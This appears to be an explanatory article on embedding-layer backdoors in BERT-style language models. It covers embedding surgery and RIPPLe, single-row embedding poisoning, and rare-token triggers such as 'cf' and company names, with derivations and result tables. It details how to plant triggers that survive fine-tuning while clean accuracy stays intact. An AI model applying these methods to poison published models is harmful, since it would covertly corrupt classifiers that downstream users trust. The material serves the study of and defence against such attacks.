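# Embedding-layer backdoors: how editing a token's vector ties a trigger to an output in transformer language models

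## Embedding matrices, trigger tokens and backdoors

An embedding-layer backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a language model by changing the vector for one token, which is a word or piece of a word. When that token appears in the input, the model gives an output the attacker chose. On other text, the model works as before.

The idea of a backdoored neural network comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks that scored well on a user's own test images but misclassified inputs chosen by the attacker. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, applied the attack to language models that users download and train further. One step of their method, embedding surgery, replaced the vectors of a few rare words with the average vector of other words. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*,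 Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) altered only one vector, which they learned by gradient descent, and called this embedding poisoning. The two language-model teams ran their main experiments on BERT-base, the smaller version of a language model that Google researchers released in 2018.

### From a sentence to a label

Suppose someone has trained BERT-base to label film reviews as positive or negative, and gives it the text "a lifeless movie". A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads, which come from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's tokeniser keeps frequent words whole and splits others into pieces. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless", which becomes "loss" and a continuation piece, "less". The tokeniser also adds a special classification marker before the text and a separator after it.

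Each token has a number that selects one row of the embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector per vocabulary entry. This step is only a lookup, so "movie" gets the same row in an admiring review as in a hostile one. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) adds two more vectors to each row, one for the token's position and one for the text segment it belongs to (BERT can take a pair of texts). The sum enters the network.

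The embedding table in BERT-base has 30,522 rows of 768 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation. The table's roughly 23.4 million numbers make up about a fifth of the model's 110 million parameters, and a single row makes up about 0.0007%.

The vectors then pass through twelve layers, each with two parts. In the attention part, the model computes three new vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of a position's query with the key of every position, scales the results, and turns them into weights that add up to one. The position receives the sum of all the values under those weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer, write the whole operation as

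softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions and d is the length of a key. BERT-base runs twelve of these operations side by side in every layer.

The other part of a layer is a small feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of two linear maps with a non-linear function between them. It acts on each position separately, using the same weights, so a token's row can affect other positions only through attention. Each part of the layer adds its output to its input and then rescales the sum.

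After the last layer, the classifier uses only the vector at the classification marker. It multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row per label, here two rows of 768 numbers, and converts the two resulting scores into probabilities. A changed embedding row can therefore affect the label only through this vector, to which attention can carry information from any token in the sentence at any of the twelve layers.

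BERT does not come with such a classifier. Its developers first trained it to fill in masked words and to recognise whether one sentence follows another in a text. Users then adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a new task or dataset. Devlin and colleagues' fine-tuning method adds the label matrix and updates every parameter, including those in the embedding matrix. They report that fine-tuning can reproduce any of their results in an hour or less on one of Google's cloud processors. The original training takes much more computation, and most users leave it to somebody else.

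### Text generation and weight tying

A model that generates text differs from this in two ways. First, each position attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Second, the model has an output matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, instead of a label matrix. It compares its final vector with each of these, turns the scores into probabilities, chooses the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

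The embedding matrix and the output matrix have the same shape, with one vector per token, so a developer can use a single table for both, a practice called weight tying. Press and Wolf recommended it in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) after finding that it improved prediction in the recurrent networks of the time. It also saves much space in small models. BERT and GPT-2 tie their weights. Among newer models, the practice depends largely on size. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues note in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their weights while those with 8 billion or more do not, and that Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep separate tables. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium models that still tie their weights.

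In a text generator with tied input and output embeddings, editing a token's row changes both how the model represents that token in its input and how likely it is to predict it. In an untied generator, editing the input row has only the first effect. The same is true of a BERT classifier, because a label matrix replaces the layer that scores vocabulary tokens.

The two roles also push a shared table toward different values. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied, after fitting a linear map between the tables. The tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied run's output matrix and only 0.525 with its embedding matrix. They attribute this to early training, when corrections from the output side are much larger. A row in a tied model therefore mostly encodes when to predict the token, and only secondarily how to read it.

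### Backdoors and trigger tokens

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model that produces a chosen output when a trigger is present and leaves other behaviour unchanged. In the attacks at issue here the trigger is a token. Write f for the original classifier, g for the altered one, t for the trigger token and y for the target label. Two conditions have to hold:

- g(x with t inserted) = y, for inputs x whose true label is not y;
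- g(x) ≈ f(x), for inputs x without t.

In Yang and colleagues' formulation, the attacker minimises the share of triggered inputs that miss the target plus a weighted penalty for any drift on clean inputs. In one example from Kurita and colleagues, BERT gave a sentence about "a lifeless movie" a 0.10% probability of being positive. With "cf" added before "lifeless", their altered model gave it a 100% probability.

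Strings of letters make good triggers because they mean nothing. Kurita and colleagues chose "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", each of which occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a corpus of books that Devlin and colleagues put at 800 million words. They give two reasons against using a common word such as "the". It would set off the backdoor in ordinary text, where the user would soon notice, and fine-tuning would probably overwrite whatever the attacker had attached to it. They also assume that the trigger doesn't change the meaning of the sentence, so a human reader would still call a negative review negative. Yang and colleagues used the same five strings, and "cf" has since become the stock example. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate what a trigger is. Later attacks have used whole phrases, sentence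 structure and writing style as triggers, but a single embedding row corresponds to only one token.

### Poisoned data, edited weights and adversarial inputs

Fendley and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "poisoning" inconsistently for more than one kind of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker slips altered examples into a training set, and the victim, who controls the training, unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model. In what they call model poisoning, the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model. Embedding poisoning belongs in the second category. Yang and colleagues build a set of sentences containing the trigger, but they use it on their own machine to compute the trigger's new embedding row, and the victim receives only the model's weights.

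An attacker using adversarial inputs needs no access to the victim's training process or weights file. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short token sequences that push an unaltered model towards a chosen prediction whatever text they accompany. On one class of examples in SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, such sequences cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Although these sequences are also called "triggers", they differ from backdoor triggers because they exploit weaknesses that training left in the model by accident. Many of them worked on other models as well. The string "cf", by contrast, has comparable power only over a copy of BERT that someone has altered.

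Official classifications make similar distinctions. According to the OECD's summary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates evasion (manipulating the input to a finished model) from poisoning, and adds supply-chain attacks for generative AI.

### The threat model

In the threat model for these backdoors, the attacker publishes altered weights, and the victim downloads them and either uses them directly or fine-tunes them first. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the attacker could plausibly claim to host a copy of a standard model or to offer a version specialised for some field. The attacker or an accomplice must later get the trigger into a text that the model will process. This is easy with a spam filter, because the spammer writes the email.

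If the victim fine-tunes the model, the backdoor has to work after training that the attacker does not control. Kurita and colleagues write FT(θ) for the weights produced by fine-tuning θ. The attacker looks for a θ that makes the backdoor work in FT(θ) while keeping the fine-tuned model about as good at its task as one fine-tuned from clean weights. Kurita and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the victim's learning rate or optimiser. Yang and colleagues test both this case and the simpler one in which the victim downloads a finished classifier and runs it unchanged.

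*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers by their access. Some can only add training data, some can rewrite weights directly, some distribute small add-on modules (adapters) that others merge into their models, and some can only upload data to a company's fine-tuning service. The paper places embedding edits under direct access to weights. That access is hard to get for a company's private model, but anyone can download a public model, change a row of its embedding matrix and upload the result under a new name.

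Such reuse is routine. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and found large family trees of models fine-tuned from one another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models two or more rounds of modification away from the original. Anyone who uses such a model depends on its original developer and everyone who modified it along the way. These figures indicate how far a backdoor could spread, but they are not evidence that anyone has planted one in a popular model.

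### Datasets, attacker knowledge and measures

The experiments repeatedly use two collections of film reviews. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains short passages labelled positive or negative, which average about ten words in the training set. IMDb contains full-length reviews with the same two labels, which average about 230 words.

Experimenters vary how much the attacker knows about the victim's data. Under full data knowledge, the attacker has the dataset on which the victim will train or test. This is realistic when the victim uses a public benchmark, and otherwise gives an upper bound on the attack's success. Under domain shift, the attacker has only a similar dataset, such as IMDb when the victim uses SST-2. In the data-free setting, which Yang and colleagues added, the attacker has no data for the task and uses general text instead. Yang and colleagues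 used passages from Wikipedia.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy describe the outcome. The attack success rate, which Kurita and colleagues call the label flip rate, is the share of triggered inputs, not already in the target class, that receive the target output. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. In a test set of 500 negative and 500 positive reviews, with "positive" as the target, the experimenter inserts the trigger into the negative reviews. If the altered model labels 490 of them positive, the attack success rate is 98%. If it labels 925 of all 1,000 reviews correctly without the trigger, clean accuracy is 92.5%.

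Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy means much alone. A model that answers "positive" to everything has a perfect attack success rate and is useless as a classifier. Yang and colleagues got nearly this result when, as a comparison for their own method, they retrained all of a model's weights on general text containing the trigger. On IMDb, the attack success rate reached 98.90%, but clean accuracy fell to 50.08%, which is about chance.

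Even an unaltered classifier has an attack success rate above zero, because it mistakes some negative reviews for positive ones and each such mistake counts as a success for the attacker. The rate is 4.2% for the unaltered SST-2 model of Kurita and colleagues and 8.96% for that of Yang and colleagues, so a reported rate of 10% would be close to the rate with no attack. To test whether a backdoor persists, experimenters fine-tune the altered model on clean data and measure the rate again.

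Comparisons between papers need some care because trigger frequency differs. Kurita and colleagues insert one trigger into an SST-2 sentence and thirty into the much longer emails of a spam dataset, about one word in eleven in both cases. Yang and colleagues insert one per hundred words. In a long IMDb review, their single altered embedding row is therefore diluted by far more ordinary text, which makes the same success rate harder to achieve.

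## Embedding surgery: giving a trigger the vector of other words

Kurita and colleagues introduced embedding surgery as one part of an attack called RIPPLES. The other part is RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning), a training objective that adjusts all of the model's weights. Both parts are meant to keep the backdoor working after the victim fine-tunes the model.

An earlier attack, described in *Humpty Dumpty* (2020), changed word vectors indirectly by altering the text on which a victim would train them. This changed which words lay close together, which in turn affected systems built on those vectors. In embedding surgery, the attacker edits the embedding matrix directly.

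### The two-level problem

Let L_P be the poisoning loss, which is low when the model gives triggered inputs the target label, and let L_FT be the victim's own loss on the task. The attacker wants

θ_P = argmin L_P(FT(θ))

where FT(θ) is again the result of the victim's fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is itself a minimisation, of L_FT, so one minimisation sits inside another. Mathematicians call this bi-level optimisation. To score a single candidate θ exactly, the attacker would have to run the victim's whole training.

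A simple attack is to minimise L_P(θ) directly by training on poisoned data, then publish the model without accounting for the victim's later fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues warn that this training can damage the general abilities that made the model worth downloading, and that clean fine-tuning can overwrite the backdoor, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

### Why the inner product of the gradients matters

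RIPPLe replaces the inner minimisation with its first step. The gradient of a loss is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. If the victim's learning rate is η, the first step of fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L_FT(θ).

For any small change δ in the weights, the poisoning loss changes by about ∇L_P(θ)ᵀδ. Putting the victim's step in place of δ gives

L_P(θ − η∇L_FT(θ)) − L_P(θ) = −η ∇L_P(θ)ᵀ∇L_FT(θ) + O(η²)

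The learning rate η is positive, so to first order the sign of the inner product of the two gradients determines whether the victim's step strengthens or weakens the backdoor. Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient of the poisoning loss is (3, 1). If the gradient of the victim's loss is (2, −1), the inner product is 5 and the step lowers the poisoning loss by about 5η, so the victim unknowingly strengthens the backdoor. If the gradient of the victim's loss is (−2, 1), the inner product is −5 and the step raises the poisoning loss by about 5η, which weakens the backdoor.

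RIPPLe therefore adds a penalty to the poisoning loss:

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ)ᵀ∇L_FT(θ))

The penalty, scaled by the coefficient λ, is zero when the two gradients agree and grows as they conflict. Under domain shift, the attacker computes L_FT on the substitute dataset. An exact gradient of the penalty would require second derivatives of both losses, but Kurita and colleagues treated the fine-tuning gradient as a constant and saw no loss of performance in preliminary tests.

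*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses the same algebra for a harmless purpose, to analyse methods that train a model to learn new tasks quickly. Its expansion shows that these methods increase the inner product between gradients from different batches of the same task, so a step on one batch also helps with another. Kurita and colleagues describe RIPPLe as an approximation of such a method.

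Some evidence from newer language models suggests that backdoors persist better when their gradients agree with those of the clean task. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares two backdoors that both began at 100% attack success. After clean fine-tuning, the one whose gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with that of the clean task fell to 70%, while the one with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%. The comparison covers only two attacks, so it supports the idea but doesn't isolate the cause.

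The derivation covers one small step, but real fine-tuning takes many. Both gradients change after the first step, and the neglected O(η²) term grows with the square of the learning rate. The penalty should therefore help least when the victim trains with large steps.

### How the surgery works

The second half of the attack relies on the trigger being rare. If a token rarely appears in the victim's data, the gradient for its embedding row is almost always close to zero, so fine-tuning barely changes the row. Kurita and colleagues reasoned that a well-chosen vector placed there would remain mostly unchanged.

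They built the vector from words that already point to the target class. To find these words, they trained a logistic regression classifier on word counts alone, with no regard to word order. The classifier assigns each word i a weight wᵢ, which is large if the word's presence favours the target class. They then adjusted the weight for frequency:

sᵢ = wᵢ / log(M / (α + freq(i)))

Here M is the number of documents in the corpus, freq(i) is the frequency of word i in the corpus, and α is a small smoothing constant. The denominator is smaller for common words, so they score higher. Suppose two words have the same weight, and in a corpus of 10,000 reviews one appears in about 1,000 and the other in about 10. The denominators are log 10 and log 1,000, so the common word scores three times as high.

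Kurita and colleagues make this adjustment because an attacker may have the wrong dataset. They conjecture that frequent words are more likely to signal approval in every field, while rare ones may do so only in one. From IMDb, the formula selected "great", "excellent", "wonderful", "best", "perfect", "7", "fun", "well", "amazing" and "loved". The "7" is presumably a rating. From Yelp, a collection of business reviews, the top word was "delicious", so the adjustment does not remove all words that belong to one field.

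Next, they fine-tuned a separate clean model on the task, read off the rows of the ten highest-scoring words, and took the mean:

v = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀) / 10

Embedding surgery replaces the row of every trigger token with this one vector. "cf" and "mn" then have the same embedding, which resembles a blend of the embeddings of "great", "excellent" and "wonderful". In RIPPLES, RIPPLe training starts from this altered model and changes all the weights, including the new rows.

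### Why an average can stand for a class

The row of each positive word can be written as vᵢ = c + eᵢ, where c is what the positive words have in common and eᵢ is specific to the word, such as the association of "delicious" with food. Averaging leaves c unchanged. If the eᵢ are unrelated to one another, they largely cancel, and the average of ten is typically smaller than a single one by a factor of √10, or about three. Kurita and colleagues argue more briefly that the mean reduces variance and is more likely to give a direction that corresponds to the target class.

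Later work on a different model suggests that such a common part exists. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) projected the GPT-2 embedding rows of 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives onto two dimensions. The positive and negative words separated, and adjectives and verbs not used to choose the projection also fell on the correct side. The researchers also looked for a single sentiment direction in the model's first layer, and a simple average gave nearly the same direction as more elaborate methods. The line from the mean of the negative adjectives to the mean of the positive ones had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction found by logistic regression, and between 0.83 and 0.95 with those found by three other methods.

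Embedding surgery uses a cruder vector. Tigges and colleagues took the difference between the mean vectors of positive and negative adjectives, which removes whatever the two groups share. Kurita and colleagues used only the positive mean, so their vector also includes what the ten words share besides positive sentiment, such as being frequent or being adjectives.

A word's embedding row also does not fully determine how the model will read it. Tigges and colleagues found that the sentiment direction carried over best to real film reviews when taken from a model's middle layers, after much processing. In the phrase "You never fail", GPT-2's representation of "fail" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side over the layers. If context can reverse the sentiment of an ordinary word, it can also override a trigger that has borrowed an ordinary word's vector. For example, a competent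 classifier still labels a review negative when it calls a film "a great disappointment", despite the word "great". Surgery should therefore give "cf" roughly the influence of a word of praise, but a backdoor needs a token that outweighs everything else in the text.

### Results for sentiment, toxicity and spam

Kurita and colleagues tested BERT-base on three classification tasks, each with a target label that an attacker might want. The target was "positive" for SST-2, "not toxic" for OffensEval, a dataset of offensive and inoffensive tweets, and "not spam" for Enron, a collection of emails. They measured every poisoned model after clean fine-tuning. For comparison, they included plain poisoning, in which the attacker trains all the weights on poisoned data without the penalty or the surgery.

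They measured clean performance as accuracy for SST-2 and as macro F1 for the other two. F1 combines the share of flagged items that were correctly flagged with the share of items that should have been flagged and were. Macro F1 averages this score over the classes, so a model cannot score well by ignoring one of them.

Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then clean performance, both in per cent. The brackets give the attacker's dataset, and "same" means full data knowledge.

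| Victim's task (attacker's data) | Unaltered model | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | Surgery, then RIPPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (same) | 4.2 / 92.9 | 100 / 91.5 | 100 / 93.1 | 100 / 92.3 |
| SST-2 (IMDb) | 4.2 / 92.9 | 14.5 / 83.1 | 99.8 / 92.7 | 100 / 92.2 |
| OffensEval (same) | 7.3 / 80.2 | 99.2 / 78.3 | 100 / 79.3 | 100 / 79.3 |
| OffensEval (Jigsaw) | 7.3 / 80.2 | 74.2 / 81.2 | 80.4 / 79.4 | 96.7 / 80.7 |
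| Enron (same) | 0.4 / 99.0 | 97.1 / 41.0 | 0.4 / 98.8 | 57.8 / 98.8 |
| Enron (Lingspam) | 0.4 / 99.0 | 97.3 / 41.0 | 24.5 / 68.1 | 60.5 / 68.8 |

Sentiment classification is a poor test of surgery because nearly every attack worked on it. RIPPLe alone succeeded at least 99.8% of the time, which left surgery almost no room to improve. The attack also succeeded every time in five runs with the trigger in different random places, so the trigger's position made no difference. Toxicity detection is a more informative test. When the attacker had only Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic online comments, surgery raised the success rate from 80.4% to 96.7%. With a Twitter dataset instead, surgery raised it from 87.1% to 100%.

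The attack largely failed on spam. Plain poisoning produced a classifier that labeled almost everything legitimate, and its macro F1 of 41.0 would alert any user. With full data knowledge, RIPPLe alone did no better than an unaltered model, and surgery followed by RIPPLe got 57.8% of triggered spam through. The rate in the last row is slightly higher, at 60.5%, but macro F1 fell to 68.8, so the victim would probably discard the model.

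Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam emails are hard to disguise because they contain strong and repeated signals, such as get-rich-quick schemes and drugs. The replacement words may also have contributed. For Enron, they included both halves of the company's name, "vince", "louise", "2001" and "attached". For Lingspam, whose legitimate messages come from a linguistics mailing list, they included "language", "linguistics", a comma and brackets. These words identify the correspondence of one office or one mailing list. No words express "not spam" the way "excellent" expresses approval, so the replacement words' vectors have less in common for the average to preserve. Even so, using the averaged vector raised the figure from 0.4% to 57.8%.

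The penalty also caused trouble on spam, where its original strength kept the model from learning the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues reduced it by a factor of 10,000 after tests on held-out Enron emails. An attacker who had only Lingspam could not have run those tests, so the last row of the table somewhat overstates how well the attack would work for them.

A result from Li, Song and colleagues (2021) suggests that the trouble was with Enron more than with spam filters in general. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, they reran RIPPLe without surgery, using Lingspam as both the target dataset and the attacker's data, and reached 85.2% with almost no loss in performance on clean emails.

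A trigger prepared for one task also transfers poorly to another. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports that RIPPLES models poisoned for SST-2 needed far more copies of the trigger to change a prediction about abusive tweets than one about film reviews of similar length. This fits how surgery works, since a vector made from words of praise has no obvious bearing on whether a tweet is abusive.

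### Company names as triggers

Kurita and colleagues also ran the full attack on SST-2 with the company names Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia as triggers. The attacker had full data knowledge and targeted the "positive" label. The attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 92%, about the same as with meaningless strings, so a trigger does not have to be gibberish. Kurita and colleagues conclude that a company or person could bias a sentiment classifier in its own favour, and that the names of celebrities and politicians could also serve as triggers.

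If the trigger is a company's name, nobody has to insert it into a text on purpose, as they would with "cf", because people who complain about the company will write its name anyway. This also exposes the attack, since a user who monitors opinion about Nvidia would soon notice that the model classifies every complaint as praise.

The 92% clean accuracy on SST-2 also can't measure the damage to ordinary sentences about cloud software companies, because film reviews rarely mention them. For the same reason, the companies' names were about as rare in the victim's data as "cf" would have been. The experiment shows that a trigger can have a meaning, but not that it can be common in the victim's training text.

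A two-way classifier is also an easy target, since the attacker only has to push a score past a threshold. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model, Llama-2, to write with a slant about topics that included OpenAI, mainly by using poisoned training examples. They used another model to rate the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The unaltered model scored 0.13, which left little room to make it more positive. The most effective attempt to make it favour OpenAI lowered the score only to 0.10, while the most effective attempt to make it hostile raised it to 0.58.

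### What surgery contributes by itself

The main results do not show how much each half of the attack contributes, because almost every method reaches a 100% attack success rate on sentiment. Kurita and colleagues therefore repeated the SST-2 experiments under harsher fine-tuning, with 2.5 times the learning rate and a quarter of the batch size. Under these conditions the methods' success rates differ, and an unaltered model has a rate of 6.3%.

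| Method | Full data | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain poisoning | 39.5 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 14.7 |
| RIPPLe | 50.5 | 29.6 | 14.3 | 10.3 |
| Surgery alone | 38.6 | 30.1 | 32.0 | 32.7 |
| Surgery, then plain poisoning | 50.7 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 57.2 |
| RIPPLe, then surgery | 34.9 | 25.7 | 38.0 | 35.3 |
| Surgery, then RIPPLe | 63.1 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 55.8 |

In the full-data column, which is the most important, surgery alone reached 38.6%, surgery followed by plain poisoning 50.7%, and surgery followed by RIPPLe 63.1%. Copying an average into the trigger's row by itself therefore raises the rate to about six times the unaltered one, but more than 60% of triggered negative reviews still keep their label.

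With surgery alone, the victim's fine-tuning, not the attacker's training, creates the link between the trigger and the label. As the model learns to treat "great" and "excellent" as signs of a positive review, it also learns to treat "cf" that way, because the row for "cf" lies close to theirs. That would explain why surgery alone gave similar results with all three substitute datasets, between 30.1% and 32.7%, while the other methods varied much more. It would also explain why surgery alone did no better, since the victim has no reason to teach the model that one word of praise decides the label, and only training on triggered examples does so.

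The order of surgery and RIPPLe matters a great deal. When Kurita and colleagues performed surgery after RIPPLe, the full-data result fell to 34.9%, below RIPPLe without surgery. In every column, the results for this order were within six points of those for surgery alone. RIPPLe trains the rest of the network to respond to the particular vector in the trigger's row, so replacing that vector afterwards evidently discards most of what the training achieved.

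One entry, for Amazon reviews, does not fit the pattern. Surgery followed by plain poisoning reached 57.2%, slightly more than the full method's 55.8%, though clean accuracy was lower (89.8% against 91.6%). Kurita and colleagues give a single figure for each combination, so the 1.4-point gap is weak evidence of which is better. Still, the result suggests that the penalty does not always strengthen the attack once surgery has supplied a good starting point.

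Their tests on a second model, XLNet, gave similar results. Under harsher fine-tuning with full data, RIPPLe reached 15.1%, barely above the unaltered model's 12.9%. With surgery beforehand, it reached 40.2%. Li and colleagues also found RIPPLe weak without surgery. They fine-tuned at twice the harsher learning rate used here and measured 18.0% on SST-2, against 8.9% for a clean model. One would expect such a drop from a penalty based on a single small step.

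Embedding surgery is a starting point for training the whole model, and on its own it is an incomplete backdoor. The ablation does not support the claim in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) that RIPPLES "easily binds" the trigger to the target label by replacing its embedding. Yang and colleagues more accurately describe surgery as a way to find a better initial vector for the trigger. That vector is also a guess, because the attacker averages ten rows without measuring how strongly the network responds to the result. A different vector in the trigger's row might have worked far better with no further training.

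## Learning one embedding row, and why other inputs are unaffected

Yang and colleagues searched for the trigger's vector instead of guessing it, as embedding surgery does. They froze every weight of a trained BERT classifier except the 768 numbers in the trigger's row, then used gradient descent to find values that made the classifier give the target label to any text containing the trigger. On SST-2, the attack success rate was 100%.

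### What the attacker minimises

As before, f is the original model, g the altered one, t the trigger token and y the target label. Write x ⊕ t for the text x with the trigger inserted. In its general form, the attacker's problem is to choose the weights of g to minimise

E[ 1{g(x ⊕ t) ≠ y} ] + λ E[ d(g(x), f(x)) ]

The first average is over texts whose true label is not y, and 1{…} equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The second term penalizes drift on clean texts, where d measures the drift and λ sets the penalty's weight.

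An attacker who retrains the whole model has to trade these terms off against each other. If only the trigger's row can change, and the trigger never occurs in clean text, the second term is zero whatever the row contains. The attacker can then forget about clean performance and maximise the success rate over the row w alone:

w* = argmax E[ 1{f_w(x ⊕ t) = y} ]

Here f_w is the original model with w in the trigger's row. Gradient descent can't work on this expression directly, because a small change in w usually flips no labels and the gradient is zero. In practice the attacker minimises a smooth loss. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, write the objective in this form. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is

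w* = argmin E[ −log p_w(y | x ⊕ t) ]

where p_w is the probability that f_w gives to the target label. A triggered text with a probability of 0.1% contributes a loss of 6.9, and one with a probability of 99% contributes 0.01. At each step the attacker inserts the trigger at random places in a batch of texts, computes the loss, and passes the gradient back through all twelve layers to the embedding matrix. The layers determine the direction of the step, but only the row moves.

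The learned row need not resemble the row of any real word. Yang and colleagues rescale it to its original length after each step, so the search is limited to vectors of that length, but they can point in any direction. A defence paper by the same first author, *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), suggests why this freedom helps. The defence needed a word that would lower a classifier's confidence by a controlled amount on every clean text. Yang, Lin and colleagues found this very hard, and sometimes impossible, to do with a single existing word, so they chose a rare word and learned a new row for it.

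In the data-free form of embedding poisoning, Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger into passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The attacker needs no task data but still needs a classifier already trained on the task, because the gradient has to pass through the classifier's weights and label matrix.

### Why an input without the token gives the same output

Let E be the original embedding matrix and E′ the altered one, so that E′[j] = E[j] for every token j other than t. A text reaches the network as tokens x₁, …, xₙ, including the markers that the tokeniser adds. The vector that enters the first layer at position i is

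hᵢ = E[xᵢ] + pᵢ + sᵢ

where pᵢ and sᵢ are the position and segment vectors. If none of the tokens is t, then E′[xᵢ] = E[xᵢ] at every position, and both models start from identical vectors. Their first layers have identical weights, so they produce identical outputs. These outputs are the inputs to the second layer, which also has the same weights in both models, and so on up to the label matrix. Therefore

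g(x) = f(x) for every x that does not contain t.

This result is stronger than the condition g(x) ≈ f(x) in the definition of a backdoor. The probabilities are identical to the last digit, provided both models run with the same arithmetic and without the random elements that some networks use in training. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found the row. A row of random numbers would also leave other inputs unaffected, so embedding poisoning's good accuracy on clean inputs comes from the lookup rather than the training.

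The proof requires that only the lookup uses the row, and that t appears nowhere in the model's whole input. In a task with two texts, a trigger in one of them can affect the model's output for the pair. An attacker who edited the classification marker's row would change the output on every input, because the tokeniser puts that marker in front of every text.

A bound on clean accuracy follows directly. Let q be the share of test texts that contain t. Only those texts can receive a different label, so

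|accuracy of g − accuracy of f| ≤ q

If one test text in 10,000 contains the trigger token, changing the token's row can change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. A user who gets the expected accuracy from the altered classifier on a test set without the trigger learns nothing about the row.

The same reasoning supports what Kurita and colleagues assumed about fine-tuning. On a text without t, the loss doesn't depend on w, so its gradient with respect to w is zero. Yoo and Kwak exploited this in federated learning, in which many clients train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines their changes. Honest clients rarely see the trigger, so the changes they send for its row are close to zero and do little to counter the attacker's. Yoo and Kwak tested the attack on SST-2 with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and let the attacker control 0.5% of the clients. The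 final attack success rate was about 93% or 98%, depending on how they divided the data among the clients. These rates rose to 98% and 99%, respectively, when the attacker also used gradients from earlier versions of the shared model, so that the row would work with more than one set of surrounding weights.

### Results with and without task data

Yang and colleagues compared learning the one row with retraining all of a model's weights on triggered text. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in per cent. The attacker's data is in brackets. The victim uses the finished classifier without further training.

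| Victim's task (attacker's data) | Unaltered model | All weights retrained | One row learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (same) | 8.96 / 92.55 | 100 / 91.51 | 100 / 92.55 |
| SST-2 (IMDb) | 8.96 / 92.55 | 100 / 92.09 | 100 / 92.55 |
| SST-2 (Amazon) | 8.96 / 92.55 | 100 / 88.30 | 100 / 92.55 |
| SST-2 (general text) | 8.96 / 92.55 | 81.54 / 62.39 | 100 / 92.55 |
| IMDb (same) | 8.58 / 93.58 | 99.14 / 88.56 | 99.24 / 93.57 |
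| IMDb (SST-2) | 8.58 / 93.58 | 98.59 / 91.72 | 95.86 / 93.57 |
| IMDb (Amazon) | 8.58 / 93.58 | 98.70 / 91.34 | 98.74 / 93.57 |
| IMDb (general text) | 8.58 / 93.58 | 98.90 / 50.08 | 98.61 / 93.57 |
| Amazon (same) | 2.88 / 97.03 | 100 / 96.42 | 100 / 97.00 |
| Amazon (SST-2) | 2.88 / 97.03 | 98.50 / 96.46 | 73.11 / 97.00 |
| Amazon (IMDb) | 2.88 / 97.03 | 99.98 / 96.46 | 99.98 / 97.00 |
| Amazon (general text) | 2.88 / 97.03 | 21.98 / 89.25 | 99.94 / 97.00 |

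The biggest differences are in the rows for general text. On SST-2, retraining all the weights gave an attack success rate of 81.54% and cut clean accuracy to 62.39%. Learning one embedding row gave 100% and left clean accuracy at 92.55%. On Amazon reviews, the fully retrained model was worse on both measures, and it still classified nearly four fifths of triggered negative reviews as negative.

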